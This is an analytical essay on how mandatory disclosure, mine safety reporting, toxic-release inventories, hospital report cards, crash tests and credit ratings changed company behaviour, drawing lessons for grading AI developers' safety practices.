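Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared about 2,700 mines covered by the new rule with about 23,500 others, using data from 2002 to 2013. Relative to the other mines, the covered ones received 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and had 13% fewer serious injuries, meaning those that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work.

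Minor citations fell too. They should have risen if inspectors had become more lenient and recorded serious violations as minor ones once serious citations had to appear in financial reports. The fall is also evidence against the multitask problem, because companies improved on minor citations even though they did not have to disclose them.

The improvement had a cost. In coal mines, output per hour of work fell by 7.1% relative to mines the rule did not cover. Christensen and colleagues assume that a miner earns $25 an hour and produces four tons of coal worth $50 each. Labour then costs $25 for every $200 of revenue, or 12.5%, and a 7.1% increase in that cost comes to about 0.9% of revenue. (Some accounts, including Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, give 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, which makes the loss of output look much smaller than it was.)

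Companies therefore gave up some money for safety, but much less than the revenue Anthropic could lose by delaying a new model for six weeks.

Investors may have been part of the reason. A company's shares fell by 0.41% on average when it announced an imminent danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that invest on ethical grounds. Both reactions were stronger than when the order appeared only on the agency's website.

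Public anger over the disaster is a rival explanation, since it could have put more pressure on large listed companies than on private owners. Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 law that followed another mining disaster and applied to every mine. The two groups of mines responded similarly that time, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The result is encouraging for AI raters, who mostly compile public documents. A similar rule for AI incidents would cover Google, Meta and Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, but might miss OpenAI, which is still private.

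### How much did toxic pollution really fall?

The studies of KLD's ratings measured pollution using the Toxics Release Inventory, which began as a late addition to a 1986 law on chemical emergencies and at first applied only to manufacturers above a certain size. Graham and Miller (2001) describe its later history in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*.

| What manufacturers reported | Period | Change |
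|---|---|---|
| All releases | 1988–1993 | −37% |
| All releases | 1993–1998 | −10% |
| All releases | 1988–1999 | −46% |
| Releases to air | 1988–1999 | −61% |
| Releases to surface water | 1988–1999 | −66% |
| All toxic waste, including what they recycled or treated | 1991–1999 | +5% |

Factories produced more toxic waste but released less of it. Manufacturing output grew by 48% between 1991 and 1999, faster than waste did, so waste per unit of output fell by about 29%. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought releases fell fastest at first partly because companies made the cheap changes early. Publicity would produce the same pattern if it changed companies' decisions only when the reasons for and against were nearly balanced.

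Disclosure's share of the fall is hard to estimate because the law covered all sizeable manufacturers at once, leaving no obvious comparison group. Congress also tightened the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in releases to water. One had closed, another had cut production because of weak demand, and the third had installed pollution controls under a legal agreement with the EPA. Bui, who studied oil refineries, concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the reported reductions but was not their only cause.

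Some of the reported reductions also occurred because factories no longer had to report. A factory that uses 10,000 pounds of a chemical or less generally doesn't have to report it. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds one year, then uses 9,900 and releases 1,900 the next. Its releases have fallen by 100 pounds, but because it stops reporting, the inventory shows a fall of 2,000. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) examined this problem with data from Massachusetts. Up to 40% of the reported decline in that state may have come from factories dropping below the thresholds, according to a research summary published by the EPA.

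The figures that factories did report were not always accurate either. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared them with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops in emissions were not always matched by drops in the readings. They also checked the reported figures against Benford's law, a pattern found in many kinds of data, in which about 30% of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow it, which suggests that factories were guessing or misreporting.

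Releases probably did fall, but by less than 46%, and disclosure caused only part of the decline. The doubts about accuracy matter less for the studies of KLD's ratings, because those studies compared rated and unrated firms that reported under the same rules. Misreporting would exaggerate the effect of ratings only if rated firms became more likely to understate their pollution.

Outsiders made the inventory more powerful by making it easier to use. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter their zip code and see who was polluting their area. Almost immediately, the president of the chemical industry's trade association warned its members that they would have to make further cuts. Reported releases fell by 4% between 1998 and 1999, compared with about 2% a year before that, but one year of data is too little to show that the website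 caused the faster decline.

### Choosing healthier heart patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on coronary bypass surgery. A hospital can improve its published death rate by performing surgery better or by operating on healthier patients.

Suppose a hospital has 90 patients with a 2% risk of dying in surgery and ten with a 20% risk. If it operates on everyone, it can expect 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 deaths, a rate of 3.8%. If it turns away the ten sickest, its published death rate falls to 2%, even though its surgeons are no better. But if those ten have a 30% risk of dying without surgery, three of them can be expected to die instead of two. A rater can adjust the figures for how ill patients are, but surgeons may notice dangers that the adjustment misses.

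*Is more information better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national records of elderly patients to compare New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country. After the report cards appeared, hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the cards did not cover. One benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*.

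Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, the cards raised the cost of care and worsened patients' health, particularly among the sickest, at least in the short run. This is worse than decoupling, in which the work does not change. The report cards in the Ontario trial were less prone to this problem because they did not include death rates.

### Strengthening the side that testers crash

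The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, runs crash tests and publishes the results. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Thirteen carmakers later changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016).

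The institute later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating for protecting the driver. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reported that only the Hyundai Tucson also earned a good rating for protecting the passenger. Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* lists the Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 as acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester as marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 as poor. According to IIHS, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

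These results are also good evidence that the test caused the redesigns, because a general improvement in engineering should have strengthened both sides of the car. The untested side serves as a comparison group within the same car. Nothing suggests that passengers became less safe than before, so the test still did good.

Carmakers had a safety reason, not just a ratings reason, to strengthen the driver's side first, because every car on the road has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. In *IIHS Reports Poorer Protection for Passengers in Small Overlap Test* (2016), IIHS said "we encouraged them to do that in the short term" if it let them protect more drivers sooner. Toyota said it was strengthening both sides in its newer designs, beginning with the 2016 Prius.

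In 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger's side as well. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's highest award (Jalopnik, *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*). None of the midsize cars in the first official round had a poor or marginal structure (The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating (Safe Home Alabama, *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*). The comparison with 2016 is rough because the vehicles were not all the same, but carmakers had evidently begun to protect passengers once the passenger-side rating counted toward the award.

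IIHS had also considered a cheaper solution, which was to choose the tested side at random. It does this in its roof-strength test, so carmakers have to reinforce both sides, as Kelsey Mays of Cars.com reported. A company that strengthened only one side would have a 50% chance of failing in public. AI raters could similarly draw their questions at random from a large pool that developers can't see.

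### What AI reporting has and lacks

Publicity worked best where officials had harms or violations to count. AI developers' records contain fewer of these, because the disasters that safety raters worry about most have not happened. Even with the incident reporting in California's SB 53, a company could take large risks for years before it had anything to report. Workplace deaths are also rare, so OSHA counts missing guardrails as well. An AI regulator could likewise count breaches of procedure, such as running agents without a monitor or launching a model before its safety tests are complete.

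AI companies' records are also hard to compare. Researchers can compare mines by injuries per 200,000 hours worked, and every car in the small overlap test hits the same barrier at the same speed. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and danger thresholds, and neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice gives them a common set. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses the same questions for every company, but they cover only disclosure.

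AI reporting most resembles the successful schemes in having legal authority behind it, since California and the European Commission can now enforce their rules. But officials still rely heavily on developers' own reports, as they did on companies' reports for the Toxics Release Inventory. OSHA and the mine agency, by contrast, send inspectors.

IIHS could not punish carmakers, but it did not have to rely on their claims because it crashed the cars itself. An AI rater could similarly run the same safety tests on every developer's latest public model. It would still need permission to test models that companies use only internally, so a developer could protect its score by not releasing its most dangerous model.

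## What credit ratings do to the companies they rate

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A poor rating makes borrowing more expensive, so credit ratings have direct financial consequences, which AI safety grades lack. To protect their ratings, companies borrow somewhat less, and some cut research. They also have a financial reason to look for a generous agency, and most pay the agency that rates them.

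### Why finance chiefs care about the rating

S&P, one of the two largest credit rating agencies, rates borrowers on a scale from AAA down to D. Investors call ratings of BBB- or better "investment grade" and the rest "speculative grade". According to the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Corporate credit ratings*, two companies with the same financial risk can get different ratings because agencies also consider business risks such as competition and the industry's prospects.

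Lenders charge weaker companies more interest. According to S&P Global Ratings, BB+ debt carried 0.34 percentage points more interest than BBB- debt in July 2024. That gap was 88% below its March 2020 peak, which implies a peak of about 2.8 points. For a company borrowing $1 billion, dropping one step from BBB- to BB+ would cost an extra $3.4 million a year at the July 2024 gap and about $28 million a year at the peak.

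Some loan contracts also raise the interest rate if the borrower's rating falls. Many investment funds are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, and regulators have used ratings to decide how much capital banks and insurers need. A finance chief can calculate much of the penalty for a bad credit rating, whereas the penalty for a bad AI safety grade, P in the earlier inequality V + P > C, is mostly a guess about harm to the company's reputation.

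### Borrowing less to protect the rating

Graham and Harvey (2001) asked finance chiefs what determines how much their companies borrow. Of the 392 who replied, 57% called their credit rating important or very important. Only financial flexibility, the wish to keep money available for new projects, scored higher, at 59%. Just 21% said the same of the potential costs of bankruptcy or financial distress, even though a credit rating is roughly a measure of that risk. Graham and Harvey think concern about the rating may be a sign of concern about distress.

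On a scale from 0 to 4, the rating's importance averaged 3.14 at large companies and 1.92 at small ones. It averaged 2.86 at listed companies and 1.68 at private ones, many of which presumably had no rating to protect. Fewer than one in ten companies answered the survey. Graham and Harvey warn in their shorter account of the survey, *How Do CFOs Make Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Decisions?*, that they could not verify that the finance chiefs acted on these opinions.

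*Credit Ratings and Capital Structure* (Kisgen, 2006) found that companies close to a rating change issued less debt relative to shares than other companies did, by about 1% of their total assets a year. The study used American data from 1986 to 2001 and counted a company as close to a change if its rating had a plus or minus sign, such as BBB+ or BBB- but not plain BBB. *Do Credit Ratings Really Affect Capital Structure?* later confirmed the pattern but argued that it applies to only some companies.

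Companies close to a rating change might borrow less for some other reason, so the best evidence comes from cases where agencies changed their own methods. In 2006 Moody's, the other large agency, revised how it adjusts the debt that companies report. *The impact of credit ratings on corporate behavior* (Kisgen, 2019) found that this revision affected companies' borrowing and investment the following year. *Managing for Ratings* (Alanis, Payne and Picard, 2020) studied companies that S&P upgraded because it had recalibrated its criteria. After the upgrade, these companies borrowed more relative to the shares they issued, and paid lower interest rates. Only 31 companies received this kind of upgrade, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

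Credit rating agencies seldom rate a company above its own government, so when they downgrade a government, they often have to downgrade the country's strongest companies too. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* reports that those companies then cut investment more than companies that had been rated below the government. A weak economy doesn't easily explain the difference, since it should have hurt the weaker companies at least as much.

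Given these studies, credit ratings very likely change important company decisions as well as what companies publish. But a company may cut investment after a downgrade simply because borrowing has become more expensive, even if it doesn't care what the agency thinks. An AI safety grade can't work this way unless someone makes a low grade cost the company money.

This pressure also affects private companies. Karagodsky (2017), in *Essays in Corporate Finance*, found that private companies close to a rating threshold held back borrowing and investment more than listed ones did. The survey found that private companies care less about ratings on average, but that may be because so many have none. Rated private companies can't easily sell shares to the public, so they may depend more on lenders.

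### Cutting research to reach a ratio

A company can protect its rating by becoming a safer borrower or by improving only the figures the agency examines. One of the most important figures is the ratio of debt to EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Agencies publish guidelines on this ratio, with thresholds at round numbers such as 2.0 and 3.0.

Suppose a company has $310 million of debt and earns $100 million a year, so its ratio of debt to earnings is 3.1. It could lower the ratio to 3.0 by repaying $10 million of debt or by cutting $3.33 million from its research budget. Research counts as a cost, so the cut would raise earnings to $103.33 million. If the company spends $33 million a year on research, this is a cut of about 10%. The lost research might have been worth far more than it cost, but the benefits would have come years after the company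 sold its bonds.

A company with the same earnings and $360 million of debt would have to cut research by $20 million to reach 3.0, so it is much less likely to try. A company with a ratio of 2.5 already meets the threshold and has no need to cut. The incentive to cut research therefore applies mainly to companies with ratios just above 3.0.

In *Real costs of corporate credit ratings* (2015), the economist Taylor Begley found this pattern in the period before companies issue bonds. Companies near a threshold were 40% more likely to cut research spending than similar companies further away, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *How Trying to Improve a Business’ Credit Rating Can Hurt Profits* (2014). For example, if 30% of the similar companies cut research, 42% of those near a threshold did. Companies near a threshold also cut research by 10%, and overheads such as advertising and training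 by 3%, relative to the similar companies.

The cuts seem to have done lasting damage. In later years, the companies near a threshold were about 25% more likely to see a fall in citations of their patents, a rough measure of how useful their inventions were, and about 12% more likely to see a fall in the return on their operating assets. Struggling companies might cut research for other reasons, but there is no obvious business reason for companies to struggle more often around a ratio of exactly 3.0.

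Since the 2008 financial crisis, S&P has also told many companies what level of a financial ratio could lead it to downgrade them. *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* (Huang, Ozel and Wang, 2025) draws on these warnings from more than 20,000 S&P reports. The share of reports with a warning rose from 9% in 2007 to 70% in 2012. Companies' ratios bunched just on the safe side of S&P's thresholds, but not around substitute thresholds that the researchers calculated from industry averages.

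Companies with less room before a downgrade borrowed less, and the investment-grade ones also paid out less to shareholders. Their profit margins tended to improve, which is ambiguous because cutting research also raises margins. Their sales also grew faster, which cost-cutting doesn't explain. S&P's warnings were credible, though it didn't always act on them. It downgraded the company or gave it a worse outlook within a year after 32% of breaches, compared with a usual rate of 18%.

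AI safety grades would create the same temptation if a contract depended on a particular letter. OpenAI's score of 2.28 in the July 2026 AI Safety Index was 0.02 short of a C+. If an important customer insisted on a C+, OpenAI could reach it by persuading two reviewers to each raise one domain grade by a single step, which would be much easier than overhauling how it monitors its agents. Customers could reduce this problem by using the numerical score instead, so that every improvement has only a small effect.

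### When the company pays the agency

Most companies pay for their own credit ratings, an arrangement called issuer pays. An agency that gives a harsh rating may lose the company's business. Companies can also approach several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable rating, which *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) calls "rating shopping".

Ratings shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. For example, two agencies might each give a certain type of company a BBB half the time and a BB half the time, independently of each other. If each company sees both ratings and publishes the better one, it will display a BB only when both agencies chose BB, which happens a quarter of the time. So 75% of these companies will display a BBB, though each agency gave it to only 50%.

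Competition among rating agencies may make ratings less accurate, because it gives companies more agencies to choose from. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings went up. Those ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded and worse at predicting which companies would default.

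Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang tried to control for differences between industries in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Huang and colleagues, however, found that S&P set looser downgrade thresholds for its bigger clients and in industries where Fitch had a larger share. Competition therefore probably makes agencies somewhat more lenient, but nobody has established by how much.

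The worst failure involved mortgage securities. Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. Investors with the safest claims were paid first, and rating agencies gave many of these claims their top rating. After house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, Moody's downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

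Having issuers pay for ratings was especially dangerous here because a few banks brought the agencies a large share of their work, and a bank could redesign a security until it just qualified for the rating the bank wanted. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that repackage other debts. They found that a leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger part of a deal than its own main model justified. The deals with the largest upward adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

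Investors didn't always want strict ratings either, because a downgrade lowers the value of bonds they already own. In 2007 Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the company's board that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes this remark in arguing that competition can make ratings less accurate.

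### The agencies' defence and the reforms

The agencies reply that their business depends on their reputation, because nobody would pay for a rating that investors ignore. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2011), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, found that agencies became stricter with companies over time. A company that would have received an A+ in 1985 could expect only a BBB+, three steps lower, in 2009. This is some evidence for the agencies' defence of their corporate ratings, but little evidence for their ratings of mortgage securities, where they had a much shorter record to protect.

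Investors also recognise some of the inflation in ratings. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, compared ratings paid for by companies with ratings paid for by investors. When the company-paid rating was more favourable, investors demanded a higher interest rate. A flattering rating therefore helps a company less when investors can compare it with a more independent one.

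In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The act also created an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine rating agencies, and required rating agencies to publish more about their methods and past accuracy and to keep sales staff out of rating decisions. But companies still pay for their ratings. Congress asked the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would assign rating agencies to mortgage securities, much as researchers assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat, but the SEC never adopted one.

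Greater openness by rating agencies may have encouraged companies to aim for particular ratings. S&P began publishing its downgrade thresholds widely when regulators and investors were asking agencies to explain themselves, and a published threshold gives companies an exact target. S&P's own handbook discourages companies from managing themselves "with an eye toward a specific rating", but Begley's results suggest that many do.

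### Who should pay for a rating?

The seemingly obvious remedy of making investors pay could lead them to keep the ratings to themselves. The economists Harold Cole and Thomas Cooley raise this objection, according to NYU Stern's *Prof. Thomas Cooley's research on credit ratings is cited* (2014). Other investors would then know less, and prices could become less accurate.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, offer another argument for letting companies pay. In their model, a company's value is the sum of its owner's effort and its underlying quality, which the owner can't change. An agency measures both imperfectly and combines them:

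rating = k × measured effort + (1 − k) × measured quality.

Investors will pay only for information they can't work out themselves. They can already predict how hard a sensible owner will work, so they want a rating based entirely on quality (k = 0). An owner who might have to sell early wants their effort to raise the sale price, so an agency paid by the company bases the rating partly on effort (k > 0).

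The average rise in the share price for each extra $1 of value that the owner creates is

k(1 − k)σ² ÷ [k² + (1 − k)²(1 + σ²)],

where σ² is the uncertainty about quality and each measurement has an error variance of 1. If σ² is 3 and k is 0.5, the price rises by 60 cents. If k is 0, it doesn't rise at all, and the owner has less reason to make the effort. It doesn't rise if k is 1 either, because investors ignore a rating that contains no information about quality.

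Competition weakens the incentive in this model too. If a second agency privately sells a trader information about quality, the trader can tell how much of the first rating reflects effort and bets against that part. This halves the price rise, to 30 cents. The threat of a second agency can also lead the first to put less weight on effort.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet's main model assumes that the rating agency never exaggerates, which critics of letting companies pay for their own ratings doubt. The model shows a benefit that would disappear if investors paid instead, but it can't show that this benefit is larger than the harm from inflated ratings. Chaigneau and Sahuguet also find that investors who care about a company's effect on society would pay for a rating that reflects effort. Donors who fund AI safety ratings are in a similar position, so a nonprofit can reward effort without taking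 money from the companies it rates.

### How AI safety grades compare

| Feature | Corporate credit ratings | AI safety grades |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Interest rates, loan terms and access to investors | Mainly reputation |
| Private information | Companies share confidential plans and forecasts | Mostly public documents and a voluntary survey |
| Who pays | Usually the rated company | Mostly nonprofits, universities and their donors |
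| Number of raters | Two dominant agencies and a smaller third | A handful, measuring different things |
| Outcome to check against | Default | None that happens often enough |

The difference in consequences probably matters most. Even with large sums at stake, companies close to a credit rating change adjusted their financing by only about 1% of their assets a year, a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a flagship AI model.

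Credit agencies can get private information because a company that wants to sell bonds usually needs a rating, whereas AI developers can refuse to answer a safety rater's survey and keep selling their models.

Nonprofit graders avoid the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay for their own ratings, but the six AI companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors may be able to shop around for lenient ones. If they do, the nonprofits' grades would become more useful, because readers could compare them with the auditors' findings, much as bond investors compare company-paid ratings with investor-paid ones. A large gap would be a reason to look more closely at the auditor.

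Credit ratings can be checked against defaults, and this is the hardest feature to copy when rating AI companies. If an agency expects 2% of 500 companies to default in a year, it expects ten defaults, and 30 would show that its ratings were too generous. If a rater correctly estimates that each of six AI companies has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, it should expect to wait about 17 years for the first catastrophe.

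Default is also an imperfect check on ratings. Carvalho, Laux and Pereira (2014), in *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating Announcements?*, used ratings from 1990 to 2011 and found that downgrades themselves made later defaults more likely. An agency can therefore look accurate partly because it helped cause the failure it predicted. Defaults can also expose bad ratings too late to protect the people who relied on them, as happened with the mortgage ratings.

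AI raters could still test their grades on events that are smaller and more frequent than catastrophes. A rater could predict how often independent testers will get past the safeguards of each company's next public model, then publish the predictions alongside the results. This would not prove that its grades predict catastrophes. But if testers got past the safeguards of companies with good grades at least as often as those of companies with bad grades, readers would have a reason to doubt the grades before a catastrophe happened.
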